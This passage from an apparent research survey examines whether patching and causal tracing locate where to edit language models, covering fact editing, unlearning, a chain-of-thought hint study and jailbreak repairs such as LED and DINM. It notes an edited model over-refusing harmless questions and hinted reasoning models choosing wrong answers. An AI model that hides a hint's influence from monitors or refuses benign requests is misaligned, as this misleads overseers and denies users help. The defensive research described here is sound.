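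A gradient is the slope at the starting point, so the estimate ignores any bend between there and the patched value. For a change in activation $\delta$, the main part of the error is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^{\top} H \delta$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the slope itself changes. Suppose the model's output is the cube of one activation, and the patch moves that activation from 1 to 2. The true effect is $8 - 1 = 7$. The slope at 1 is 3, so attribution patching gives 3. Adding the second-order term gives 6, and making the change in two half-steps, each with its own correction, gives 6.75.

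| Model | Task | Attribution patching | Corrected, one step | Corrected, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-410M | Names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The correction worked well on the name task in most models, but in Pythia-410M a single step overshot and more than doubled the error. Even with five steps, the correction helped very little on questions about facts, where attribution patching was least accurate.

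Most of the curvature comes from the network downstream of the patched component. Zhang and Wang found that the full network's curvature was 2 to 66 times the component's and almost uncorrelated with it. Earlier corrections used only the component's curvature, so they could not remove most of the error.

Attribution patching can rank attention heads fairly well even when it estimates the size of their effects poorly. On the name task in GPT-2, it found 19 of the 20 heads with the largest true effects, and the corrected version found all 20. But it can badly misplace individual heads. It ranked the head with the 7th-largest true effect 27th, and the corrected version ranked it 12th.

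Zhang and Wang also use the size of the correction, relative to the original estimate, to decide which components to check. In Pythia-410M, this method flagged 40% of components and caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. Weight-importance scores such as SNIP rely on a similar linear assumption and probably have similar errors.

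### Where a signal takes effect and where training put it

Even an accurate patching result can identify a component that merely passes a signal on. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, tried to find the weights that produce the signal in the first place. They used pairs of models with the same architecture, a base model and a version trained to follow instructions. Keeping the prompt fixed, they copied the weights of one head or neuron from the trained model into the base model. They scored each copy by how far it moved the base model's internal state towards an "instruction direction":

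$$\text{weight-patching score} = \frac{\text{base with copied weights} - \text{base}}{\text{trained} - \text{base}}$$

For comparison, they copied activations between the same two models and scored them the same way. They tested Llama models with 3, 8 and 13 billion parameters on six kinds of instruction, such as writing entirely in capital letters.

On the capital-letters task, copying activations mainly identified heads in the middle layers, while copying weights mainly identified neurons in early layers. Removing a few of the heads sharply reduced performance, but restoring only those heads recovered little of it. The neurons had a strong effect in both tests. Sun and colleagues conclude that the early neurons help create the signal and that the heads collect it and pass it on.

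To check this, they traced back from the top 20 heads to the neurons that supplied them. On average across tasks, weight patching had also found roughly 35% of these neurons, rising to about 55% for the best-matching head. This is reasonable support for a link, but it leaves many neurons unaccounted for.

The same may be true of refusal. Refusal depends on certain attention heads, but when Zhou and colleagues ran a cruder version of this experiment, swapping attention weights in Llama-2, the results suggested that safety training mostly changed other parts of the model.

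Weight patching detects only differences between the two models, so it would miss a component that refusal needs but that training left unchanged. It is also slow, taking about 20 days to test every neuron in the 13-billion-parameter model exactly. A gradient estimate took 28 seconds but agreed with the exact test on only 49% of the top 1,000 neurons.

Finding the source of a failure doesn't settle where to edit, either. Sun and colleagues used the scores to decide how to merge several specialised models, and report that their method had the best average performance of those they compared. This is some evidence that the scores can guide changes to weights, but the study didn't use them to repair a safety failure.

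### Seven attempts to locate the influence of a hint

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, November 2026) shows how a promising location can disappear under further testing. The researchers gave DeepSeek-14B, an open reasoning model, 398 multiple-choice questions. One version of each question included a claim that a Stanford professor favoured a particular wrong answer. The model chose the suggested answer 112 times, including 48 cases where it had answered correctly without the hint.

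The researchers then tried to find where the hint influenced the model. They copied activations from the run without the hint into the run with it, and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct answer returned. Copying at a useful location should restore more of this preference in cases where the hint had changed the answer than in matched cases where it had not.

One study included seven tests. The first scanned six layers at each of the last 24 token positions, using 33 changed cases and 33 controls, and found places where restoration was greater in the changed cases. But in a test that patched the places selected by the scan, the difference reversed, and it was also negative in a held-out test. None of the other four tests found greater restoration in the changed cases. The scan covered 144 places, so some would probably have looked promising by chance. A study that stopped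 after the scan could have reported a location that further tests would not support.

Li, Ma and colleagues do not claim that the hint's influence has no location. It may be spread across the network, or their methods may have missed it. Their score also makes the negative results hard to interpret. They divide the patch's effect on the model's preference by the hint's effect, which can be tiny in the controls, and limit the result to between 0 and 1. If a hint lowered the preference by 0.1 and a patch raised it by 0.2, the patch would receive a perfect score for a trivial change. Such high scores among the controls could hide a real difference.

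### What careful patching can establish

Defenders of patching reply that many of these problems come from reading too much into a valid experiment. Heimersheim and Nanda argue that a patching result always concerns a particular contrast between prompts. In both circuits of the toy model, patching correctly shows whether restoring a given head brings refusal back on a given jailbreak. The mistake is to infer from this whether refusal needs the head, or whether the head is the best place for a repair.

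They recommend using closely matched prompts to find candidate components, then a much wider range of prompts to confirm a proposed circuit. They also note that compensation is usually incomplete, so removing an important component normally still has a visible effect. This was true of the name movers, though the effect was small enough to underestimate easily.

Several of these errors can also be checked for in practice. For example, restoring layers separately shows how much a window contributed. Gong and colleagues ruled out general damage as the explanation for their result by testing matched sets of wrong heads, and the held-out test in the hint study prevented a false discovery. Few of the studies that located refusal components report checks this strict.

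Asiaee proposes that researchers also state which prompts and interventions a score is meant to represent, so that it becomes an estimate of a well-defined average. For a score between 0 and 1, a simple formula then gives a cautious margin of error. With $n$ independent tests and 95% confidence, it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2n}}$$

A margin of 0.05 requires 738 tests. The hint study's scan had 33 changed cases, which gives a margin of about 0.24. The formula assumes that the researcher chose the component and the number of tests in advance. Asiaee also gives intervals that remain valid when researchers check results repeatedly and stop once the evidence looks strong enough, and shows how to adjust for sampling that concentrates on suspected failures.

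## Whether the place where a fact is found is the best place to change it

Even a patching result that passes every check shows only how a model responds when someone restores an activation. Most studies that test whether the place where patching finds an effect is also a good place to edit use facts, because it's easy to check whether a model gives the old answer or the new one.

Meng and colleagues averaged causal tracing results over many facts to choose the layer where ROME writes a new fact. Some developers of editing methods still choose layers this way. For example, *Moir* (2026) traces Llama-3.1-8B and edits the six neighbouring layers with the largest total effect.

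### Tracing and editing the same 652 facts

Hase and colleagues ran the first direct test of whether the place where a fact is found is the best place to edit it. They used GPT-J, which has 28 layers, and CounterFact, a dataset that pairs each fact with a false answer for the edit to insert. They kept 652 facts that GPT-J already completed correctly.

For each fact, they traced the MLP layers and recorded the largest effect at any token in each layer, as a fraction of full recovery. They then used ROME to insert the false answer at a single layer, and did this separately for layers 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28. Their main measure of success was the rewrite score:

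$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}}(\text{false answer}) - p_{\text{before}}(\text{false answer})}{1 - p_{\text{before}}(\text{false answer})}$$

An edit that raises the false answer's probability from 0.02 to 0.51 scores 0.5, because it achieves half of the possible increase.

Tracing was generally a poor guide to where to edit a fact. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and how easily it could be rewritten was −0.13, so facts with larger effects were slightly harder to rewrite. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. For many facts, the tracing effect peaked in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but edits to layers 4 to 9 still changed them.

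Hase and colleagues also measured how well they could predict rewrite scores, using $R^2$, which is 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average and 1 for perfect predictions. They got an $R^2$ of 0.947 from knowing only which layer they had edited, 0.016 from knowing only the tracing effect, and 0.948 from knowing both.

Tracing might fail here because facts are spread over so many layers that every edit changes some of the layers storing the fact. To test this, the researchers repeated the analysis on the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. Adding the tracing effect as a predictor raised $R^2$ only from 0.927 to 0.929. They also tried locating facts by ablating MLP outputs, and again found correlations near zero. That result matters for refusal research, which relies heavily on ablation.

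Inserting a false fact is also quite different from what tracing does, which is to restore a true one. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four other editing tasks. For the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", where the original task was to change "Spain" to "Sweden", they were:

- **Tracing reversal:** make the model give the answer it gives when noise hides the university's name.
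- **Fact erasure:** make "Spain" less likely.
- **Fact amplification:** make "Spain" even more likely.
- **Fact forcing:** make "Spain" more likely when noise hides the university's name.

Fact forcing has little practical use, but it has the same input and goal as causal tracing. The researchers tried each task with ROME, with MEMIT (a similar method that spreads the change over several layers), and with fine-tuning of either one MLP layer or five adjacent ones. Across all tasks and methods, adding the tracing effect raised $R^2$ by at most 0.032. The largest increase came from fact forcing with five-layer fine-tuning, and even there a developer would have done better to ignore the tracing results and always edit an early-to-middle layer.

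### Whether the edits worked too well

A weakness of the main ROME experiment is that almost every edit succeeded, so there was hardly any variation for tracing to predict. The average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last.

This also makes the $R^2$ of 0.947 for layer choice less impressive. The study's published prediction errors imply that the average score at layer 28, the last layer, was close to zero. Most of the variation is therefore the gap between that layer and the others, so the result shows that ROME shouldn't edit the last layer but is little help in choosing among the rest.

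A fairer question is how much of the variation *within* layers the tracing effect explains:

$$\frac{R^2_{\text{both}} - R^2_{\text{layer}}}{1 - R^2_{\text{layer}}}$$

The last column of this table shows the formula applied to some of Hase and colleagues' results. The paraphrase score is the rewrite score for reworded prompts.

| Task and measure | Edit | $R^2$, layer only | $R^2$, layer and tracing | Share of the rest explained by tracing |
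|---|---|---|---|---|
| New fact, rewrite score | ROME | 0.947 | 0.948 | 2% |
| New fact, rewrite score | Fine-tuning, 1 layer | 0.756 | 0.758 | 1% |
| New fact, rewrite score | Fine-tuning, 5 layers | 0.775 | 0.777 | 1% |
| New fact, rewrite score | MEMIT | 0.677 | 0.678 | Under 1% |
| New fact, paraphrase score | ROME | 0.279 | 0.303 | 3% |
| Erasure, rewrite score | Fine-tuning, 1 layer | 0.643 | 0.646 | 1% |
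| Fact forcing, rewrite score | Fine-tuning, 1 layer | 0.697 | 0.724 | 9% |
| Fact forcing, rewrite score | Fine-tuning, 5 layers | 0.634 | 0.666 | 9% |

The objection mostly doesn't apply to the fine-tuning edits. Layer choice left about a quarter of the variation in their scores unexplained, and tracing explained only about 1% of that remainder. For the paraphrase score, layer choice left much more unexplained, and tracing explained about 3%. ROME's near-perfect success is therefore not the main reason for the negative result.

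Even these small shares may overstate how useful tracing is, because $R^2$ doesn't show whether a relationship is positive or negative. When Hase and colleagues averaged ROME's scores on several measures, they found that in most layers, edits to facts with larger tracing effects tended to score slightly worse.

The neighborhood score is a weaker test. It measures whether an edit leaves facts about similar subjects unchanged, such as facts about Marseille after an edit about Paris. For new facts, even the choice of layer explained only about 1% of the variation in this score, so there was little reason to expect tracing to explain more.

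Tracing by itself never explained more than about 10% of the variation in rewrite scores, even for fact forcing. This addresses another possible objection, that these comparisons attribute to layer choice any variation that layer and tracing both predict.

Causal tracing may also be too unstable to locate individual facts. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that tracing placed the Eiffel Tower's location at layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the prompt's wording. Such shifts could hide a real link between where a fact is and where it's easiest to edit. Even if they explain the result, tracing is no more useful to a developer, who would face the same instability.

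### Why an edit can work somewhere else

Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing shows where a model carries information about the answer while it processes a prompt, but not where an edit would best change that answer. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so an edit at one layer can override what several others contribute.

"Does Localization Inform Editing?" suggests that "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." But it also notes that swapping a transformer's layers usually does great damage, because later layers depend on receiving the right information from earlier ones. Where a fact enters the residual stream should therefore matter. The paper does not resolve this conflict.

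Tracing was still useful for finding roughly where to edit. It drew attention to the early and middle MLP layers at the last token of the subject's name, and ROME works better on average when it targets that token. But tracing didn't show which layer was best to edit for a particular fact.

The best layer to edit also depends on which side effects a developer cares about. Editing a model to change an island's location, for example, might also make it describe the island as a university campus. To measure this damage, Hase and colleagues had the original model write short descriptions of each subject and checked how much the edit lowered the probability the model gave them. Edits to later layers generally did less of this damage, although the other measures mostly favoured earlier layers. Combining this measure with the others moved the best layers slightly towards the middle of the network.

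### Results from newer models

Tracing individual facts may add so little partly because nearly all facts have the same best layer for editing. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, tested this in GPT-2 XL, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-3-12B. They edited every fact at every layer, then compared the best layer for each fact with the single layer that worked best across the dataset.

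The single layer did nearly as well as the best layer for each fact in most of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, and in five of them the difference was not statistically significant. In Llama-2, for instance, the single layer rewrote facts from one dataset with 96.7% accuracy, compared with 96.9% for the best layer for each fact. One of the larger gaps was in Gemma-3 on a dataset of biographies, where the single layer reached 85.4% and the best layer for each fact reached 93.0%. These gaps probably overstate the true difference, because the best layer for each fact was chosen after seeing the results, and some layers may have come out best by luck.

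Average tracing results don't reliably identify this shared layer either. On the same biographies, the layer that tracing selected in Gemma-3 reached only 68.2%. Datta and colleagues propose choosing the layer $L$ with the highest value of

$$\sum_{\text{facts}} \nabla_{\theta_L} \ell(\text{old answer}) \cdot \nabla_{\theta_L} \ell(\text{new answer})$$

where $\theta_L$ is the layer's weights and $\ell$ is the training loss on an answer. The value is high when small changes to the same weights strongly affect both answers. Unlike tracing, this score takes account of the planned edit.

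A method designed for choosing where to edit usually chose better layers than tracing did, although the average improvement in GPT-2 XL was only about 2%. Tracing in turn did better than choosing layers at random, so average tracing results contain some information about where to edit, though less than the designed method can use.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) compares tracing with editing in models that generate text in different ways. A masked diffusion model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps, in any order, instead of writing from left to right. Park and Jo studied two of these, LLaDA and Dream, and two ordinary language models of similar size, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

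In all four models, tracing pointed to the early and middle MLP layers at the last token of the subject, and edits worked well in that broad region. But how closely tracing and editing success matched from layer to layer varied between models. Park and Jo applied MEMIT edits to different four-layer windows in the two diffusion models and compared the success of the edits in each window with the average tracing effect there. The rank correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits still worked well in later layers even though the tracing effect had fallen.

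The weak correlation in Dream wasn't specific to causal tracing, since a gradient method and ablation both ranked the model's layers almost exactly as tracing did, with correlations of 0.98. *LACUNA* (2026) warns that agreement between such methods doesn't show that any of them is right. But even if they had located the facts in Dream correctly, those locations would have been a poor guide to which layers could be edited.

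The best token to edit can also differ from the one where tracing finds the largest effect. In DiffuGPT, a smaller diffusion model, tracing effects were largest at the first token of the subject, but edits there succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 91% at the last token. Park and Jo chose their final edit sites by trying them out.

Results are also mixed for models that handle images or sound:

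- *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared layers chosen by tracing with simply using the last three layers of Gemma-3. The traced layers made the intended change 95.2% of the time, compared with 94.8%. They did better on a detailed test of generalization (75.0% against 70.9%) but worse on a detailed test of side effects (17.4% against 19.8%, where higher is better).
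- *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) is the clearest evidence in favour of tracing. It reports that layers and word positions with larger average tracing effects also gave better and more specific edits.

The positive results are averages over many facts, so they don't contradict Hase and colleagues' finding about individual facts. Averaged tracing results can narrow the search to a region, but choosing which layer to edit still requires trial edits or a score designed for that choice.

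### Testing an optimised edit at random heads

Researchers often treat a successful edit as evidence that they found the right location. Wang and Veitch tested this reasoning on truthfulness in Alpaca-7B. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions, and the 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads that their probes had selected.

They first tried inference-time intervention, a simple edit from earlier work that steers each chosen head along the difference between its average activations on true and false answers. They scored replies by multiplying ratings for truthfulness and informativeness, so that a model couldn't do well by giving empty answers. The edit worked much better at the 16 probed heads than at random sets of 16 ($p = 1.6 \times 10^{-8}$), where it often had no noticeable effect.

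The comparison is biased, so it is weaker evidence that the probed heads are special than it appears. The probes and the edit both rely on how well a head's activations separate true answers from false ones. If a head separates them poorly, the simple edit will mostly be noise, even if some other edit at the same head would work well.

Wang and Veitch therefore searched for the best possible edit at each set of heads. They turned the questions into pairs, each with a truthful answer $y^+$ and a false answer $y^-$ to a question $x$, and used 6,560 pairs for training. They then trained the edit with IPO, a method for teaching models to prefer some answers to others, which minimises

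$$\left[ \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x) \,/\, \pi_0(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi(y^- \mid x) \,/\, \pi_0(y^- \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\tau} \right]^2$$

Here $\pi$ is the edited model's probability for an answer and $\pi_0$ is the original model's. With $\tau = 0.1$, the logarithm's target is 5. Reaching it would make the truthful answer about 150 times more likely, relative to the false one, than it was in the original model. Because the target is finite, training doesn't push the model further once the model reaches it, which helps limit side effects.

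To confine the edit to a set of heads $S$, they used a form of LoRA that changes the residual stream $r$ after an attention block to

$$r' = r + (a \cdot o) \sum_{h \in S} W_h b_h$$

The vector $o$ contains the outputs of all the heads in that layer, and $W_h$ is the matrix through which head $h$ writes to the residual stream. Training sets the vectors $b_h$, which determine what the edit adds, and $a$, which determines how strongly it acts on a given input. The simple edit uses a constant strength instead of $a \cdot o$ and the difference in average activations instead of $b_h$.

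The probed heads lost their advantage with the optimised edit, and many of the random sets that had barely responded to the simple edit did just as well.

Sixteen heads might give an edit enough freedom to change almost anything, so Wang and Veitch also drew 24 single heads at random and optimised an edit at each. Five of these edits did as well as training all the heads. If the sample is typical, about 200 of Alpaca's heads would work, but with only 24 draws the true number could plausibly be from about 70 to 430. The choice of head still matters somewhat, since the other 19 edits did worse.

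None of the five successful heads had high probe accuracy, but this is weak evidence against probes because a random draw of 24 heads would contain, on average, fewer than one of the 16 probed heads. The comparison between sets of 16 is more informative.

The formula also shows that these edits may be only partly local. As Wang and Veitch describe the method, the edit writes only through selected heads, but its strength, $a \cdot o$, can depend on every head in the layer. An edit at a random head might use information about truthfulness from a more informative head in the same layer. The experiment shows that a correction can enter the network in many places, but not that each place contains the information needed to decide when to apply it. Repeating the experiment with a constant strength would help separate the effect of the edit's location from that of the information used to set its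 strength.

The probed heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, which measure the probabilities a model gives to fixed answers, rather than the text it writes. These heads may have a special connection to how the model rates answers, even if they have none to how it generates them.

### What a successful edit proves

Wang and Veitch distinguish several things that localization could mean. In the weakest sense, it means that editing a location can change the behaviour, which any successful edit trivially proves. In the strongest sense, it means that the location is unique, or at least necessary for the behaviour. A developer who wanted to monitor a model's truthfulness by watching a few heads would need something close to this. There may be useful meanings in between, but they argue that none can apply to a location that is no better than a random one.

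A successful edit is therefore better evidence when edits at random sites fail, but only if researchers optimise those edits equally carefully, which means tuning the settings for each site. Wang and Veitch, for example, used a learning rate 20 times higher for single heads than for all heads together. Deng and colleagues' jailbreak repair worked much better at their selected heads than at random ones, but they applied the same repair to both, so their comparison is more like Wang and Veitch's test of the simple edit than the test of the optimised one.

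### Removing knowledge so that it stays removed

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) partly defend localization. They agree that causal tracing is a poor guide to editing, but argue that a better understanding of the mechanism can show where to edit. They also use a stricter test of success, since a model that no longer gives dangerous information in answer to one form of a question may not have forgotten it.

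Their argument depends on models recalling facts in two stages. Early MLP layers look up facts about a subject and add them to the residual stream, then later components extract the relevant fact and turn it into an answer. Causal tracing and attribution patching both score components by their effect on the output, so Guo and colleagues expected them to favour the extraction stage. An edit there could block one route to the answer but leave the fact in the residual stream, where other components could still use it. Similarly, Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning models to forget knowledge had changed how the models retrieved it but had not erased it.

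Guo and colleagues tested Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, mainly on which sport each of 1,567 athletes plays. To find the lookup stage, they trained probes to read the athlete's sport at each layer and chose the MLPs in the layers where the probes' accuracy rose quickly, roughly 2 to 8. For CounterFact, whose answers are too varied for such probes, they used path patching to find the components that write the answer, then the MLPs that feed into those components.

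They then fine-tuned only the chosen components, with about the same number of trainable parameters for the lookup, traced and random sites. The training also rewarded the model for keeping other facts and its general language ability. One experiment trained the model to forget the sport of every basketball player. The table shows how often it still gave the right sport afterwards, in the prompt format used for training and in multiple-choice questions.

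| Components trained | Original format (lower is better) | Multiple choice (lower is better) | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup MLPs | 0.2% | 11.0% | 61.3% |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 61.1% |
| Chosen by attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 60.2% |
| Random | 95.2% | 82.2% | 61.2% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 59.5% |

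Training the components chosen by attribution patching gives the clearest example of a repair that only looks complete. The resulting model never gave the right sport in the original format, but it did so for 77% of the multiple-choice questions. Training the lookup MLPs avoided this problem, and training the whole model largely did too, with multiple-choice scores of 11.0% and 19.6% respectively. Random guessing among the four options would score about 25%, so the difference between these two scores is not good evidence that one model remembers more than the other. In this experiment, training the wrong components worked much worse than training the whole model.

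Editing the lookup site had a clearer advantage when the task was to change which sport the models associated with individual athletes. On multiple-choice questions, models edited there gave the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than models edited at any other site in the main comparison.

Guo and colleagues also tested whether the old facts would come back. They retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the changed athletes and tested them on the other half. Retraining recovered up to 63% of the lost accuracy after edits to traced sites, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup site. However, they describe random and unlocalized edits as "competitive" in this test, so the result is stronger evidence against tracing than for the lookup site. On CounterFact, the test was uninformative because models relearned at most 7% regardless of which site was edited.

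After edits at traced sites, probes could still recover the original sport almost perfectly from early layers. Part of this result is guaranteed, because the traced sites in Gemma-7B were mostly in later layers, and editing a later layer can't change what earlier layers compute.

The poor result for random components in the table may also be partly due to tuning. Guo and colleagues tuned the learning rate for the lookup site, causal tracing and the whole model, but reused the causal tracing settings for random components. The random edit barely changed the model's answers even in the original format, which suggests that those settings didn't suit it. Guo and colleagues also tried randomly chosen MLPs with the settings they had tuned for the lookup site. The lookup site still did better on multiple-choice questions, so tuning probably doesn't explain all of its advantage.

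### Evidence that random sites can be enough

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, reached a more negative conclusion with Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B. They used TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors, and trained the models to forget a tenth of them. Each edit site was smaller than a whole MLP block and consisted of a set of value vectors, the weights that determine what a neuron adds to the residual stream when it is active.

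Forgetting more usually means losing more of everything else, so comparing methods at a single moment in training can be misleading. Lee and colleagues instead measured the area under a curve that plots how much a model retained against how much it had forgotten. A larger area means a better trade-off. They compared three published ways of choosing the most relevant 10% of value vectors with choosing 10% at random:

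| Model | Random vectors | Three localization methods |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.529 | 0.491–0.525 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.582 | 0.508–0.542 |

The three methods might have found the wrong vectors. To rule this out, Lee and colleagues put the knowledge in a known place by letting only a random 10% of the vectors change while a model learned the facts. They then tried to remove the facts by training either those vectors or a different random 10%. With four unlearning methods and both models, they found no significant difference between the two sets of vectors (every $p$-value was above 0.3).

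Their training objectives depended only on the model's final output, which might fail to exploit the advantage of knowing where the facts are stored. So they also trained Llama's MLP layers directly to produce the same outputs as those layers in a model that had never learned the facts. Training the other vectors matched those outputs about as well as training the ones that held the knowledge.

These results don't necessarily conflict with *Mechanistic Unlearning*. Lee and colleagues drew their random vectors from the entire network, so every random set probably included some in the early layers that Guo and colleagues recommend editing. The depth of an edit could therefore matter a lot even if the choice of neurons at that depth doesn't. Lee and colleagues also measured the balance between forgetting and retention, while the main advantage of editing the lookup site in *Mechanistic Unlearning*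 was on questions in a new format. Finally, Lee and colleagues used facts that the models had learned in a short round of fine-tuning, which a model may store differently from facts it learned in pretraining.

A direct test would edit facts learned in pretraining, using either the neurons that seem most relevant or random neurons in the same layers. It would optimise both edits and check whether the original facts return in new formats or after retraining.

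## Where edits against jailbreaks and toxic output have worked

Researchers have less evidence about where to edit for safety than about where to edit facts, because few have made the same safety repair at several places in a network and compared the results. Two studies from 2024 did, and their results seem to conflict. In one, edits to early and middle layers made Mistral-7B much more resistant to jailbreaks, while an edit to a late layer barely helped. In the other, editing the last layer of a Mistral-7B model worked best. Newer repairs target neurons, attention heads, or whichever layers react to a particular prompt. All of this work used open models, and none of it repaired a leading laboratory's deployed system.

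### Editing early layers to change late ones

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) developed a repair called LED, which locates two things, in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Layer-specific Editing*. They first looked for safety layers by removing runs of consecutive layers and asking the shortened model plain harmful questions. If the model answered one, every layer in the removed run got a point. They took the layers with the most points across all questions to be the safety layers. In all four models tested, these were mostly early layers, and in Mistral-7B the top five were layers 2 to 6. The count is imprecise because an unimportant layer can get points when it is removed along with important ones.

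LED then looks for toxic layers, where a harmful answer is already taking shape. The researchers gave the model successful jailbreaks and converted the residual stream after each layer directly into scores for the next token, as if that layer were the last. For a token $t$ from the harmful reply, layer $l$ gets the score

$$T_l = \frac{v_l(t)}{\max(v_l)}$$

where $v_l$ contains the scores of all possible tokens. If a layer gives "Sorry" 0.6 and "Sure" 0.4, and the harmful reply begins with "Sure", the layer's toxic score is 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. Layers that averaged above 0.5 counted as toxic. LED numbers Mistral's 32 layers from 0, and its toxic layers were the last three, 29 to 31.

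The repair doesn't edit the toxic layers. Zhao, Li and colleagues thought it impractical to remove all the harmful knowledge from them, so LED changes earlier layers until the toxic layers favour a refusal. For each toxic layer $t$, with hidden state $h_t$, training minimises

$$L = -\log P(\text{safe reply} \mid \text{harmful prompt}, h_t)$$

In Mistral, LED edited the five safety layers and three middle layers, 13 to 15, that had contributed little to refusal. Across five kinds of jailbreak, the average attack success rate fell from 97% to 11%. The model's score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of how well it answers open-ended questions, fell only from 7.26 to 7.08. In Llama-2-7B, which was already harder to jailbreak, no attack succeeded more than 0.9% of the time after the edit.

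The study also compared different edit sites in Mistral. The table averages its published results for four of the attacks.

| Layers edited | Average ASR | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 7.26 |
| 4 (a safety layer) | 21% | 6.94 |
| 13 | 25% | 7.13 |
| 26 | 87% | 7.04 |
| 2–9 | 9% | 6.64 |
| 2–6 and 13–15 | 11% | 7.08 |
| 2–6 and 26–28 | 24% | 6.78 |

Depth clearly mattered for this edit, since layer 26 was a far worse site than layers 4 and 13. Editing layer 13 worked almost as well as editing layer 4 and reduced the model's general ability less, but the search for safety layers would not have identified layer 13. The table covers only one layer of each kind and gives no margins of error, so it can't show whether safety layers are better edit sites than middle layers.

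In the table, editing layers 2 to 6 together with 26 to 28 worked slightly less well than editing layer 4 alone, even though the larger edit could also change layer 4. The outcome must therefore depend on how the training went, or on chance, as well as on which layers the edit could change.

Knowing the safety layers was not enough for a good repair. Ordinary LoRA training on the same data, applied throughout the network, lowered the average ASR for the five attacks only to 48%. Confining LoRA to the safety layers made little difference to any attack except one. The researchers suggest that LED does better because it trains the output of several layers at once, while LoRA trains only the final output. This is plausible, but LoRA also restricts how the weights can change, and it improved considerably with more data. A cleaner test would keep LED's way of changing the weights and train only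 the final output.

### Editing the last layer

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing*, proposed a method called DINM that edits the layer it identifies as toxic. To find this layer, it feeds the model a safe reply and an unsafe reply to the same jailbreak and compares the hidden states $h_\ell$ at each layer $\ell$:

$$\ell_{\text{toxic}} = \arg\max_{\ell} \lVert h_\ell^{\text{safe}} - h_\ell^{\text{unsafe}} \rVert_2$$

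In Mistral-7B-v0.1, this method picked the last layer, number 32, for all 1,350 test prompts. In Llama-2-7B-chat, it picked layer 29 for 85% of them and a later layer for the rest.

These results may have little to do with toxicity. Vectors in the residual stream tend to get longer as they pass through the network, so the distance between the vectors for almost any two different replies would probably be largest near the end. Running the same comparison on pairs of harmless replies would test this.

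DINM then trains one weight matrix in the chosen layer's MLP block for ten steps, using a single jailbreak and a safe reply to it. A penalty discourages changes to the model's answer to one ordinary request. DINM also ends every prompt with an instruction to answer correctly if the request is reasonable.

Wang and colleagues tested each edited model on the jailbreak used for the edit, on the harmful question without the attack, and on combinations with other questions and attacks. A classifier labeled the replies safe or unsafe. The table shows average results for Mistral edited at different layers. The fluency score is based on short runs of words, and higher is better.

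| Change to Mistral | Safe replies | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 5.34 |
| Added instruction only | 72% | 5.89 |
| Instruction and edit at layer 1 | 68% | 5.31 |
| Instruction and edit at layer 15 | 77% | 5.90 |
| Instruction and edit at layer 31 | 78% | 5.05 |
| Instruction and edit at layer 32 | 97% | 4.58 |

The researchers conclude that edits work better the closer they are to the toxic layer. However, editing layer 31, right next to it, worked hardly better than editing layer 15. Most of the difference is a jump at the last layer. The paper lists training settings only for layer 32, and the other layers might have done better with their own settings.

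The paper's main evidence for locating the toxic layer is a comparison with editing a randomly chosen layer. For Mistral, the random-layer results are identical to those for layer 1, so the comparison seems to rest on a single unlucky draw, since editing that layer did worse than the added instruction alone. The choice of layer made less difference in Llama-2. The instruction alone gave 65% safe replies, adding an edit at a random layer gave 80%, and DINM gave 89%. Editing a random layer therefore produced about two-thirds of DINM's improvement over the instruction alone.

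The edit had side effects in Mistral. Accuracy on general-knowledge questions fell from 51.2% to 47.5%, and the model became worse at summarising text. It also refused some harmless questions, such as which city is the seat of the International Criminal Court.

A further experiment suggests that a repair doesn't have to change the located weights. Wang and colleagues estimated the toxicity of those weights by comparing them with a probe for toxic comments. DINM reduced this measure by just 2.72%, and DPO, a standard training method that teaches a model to prefer some replies to others, left it almost unchanged. In a separate test, 94% of Mistral's replies were safe after DPO and 97% after DINM. The researchers infer that DPO steers the model's activations around the toxic weights, which a new attack might reactivate, while DINM partly erases them. But a change of 2.72% seems too small to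 explain DINM's effect. DINM preserved Mistral's abilities much better than DPO, which reduced the model's accuracy on general-knowledge questions to 6.1%.

### Whether the two results conflict

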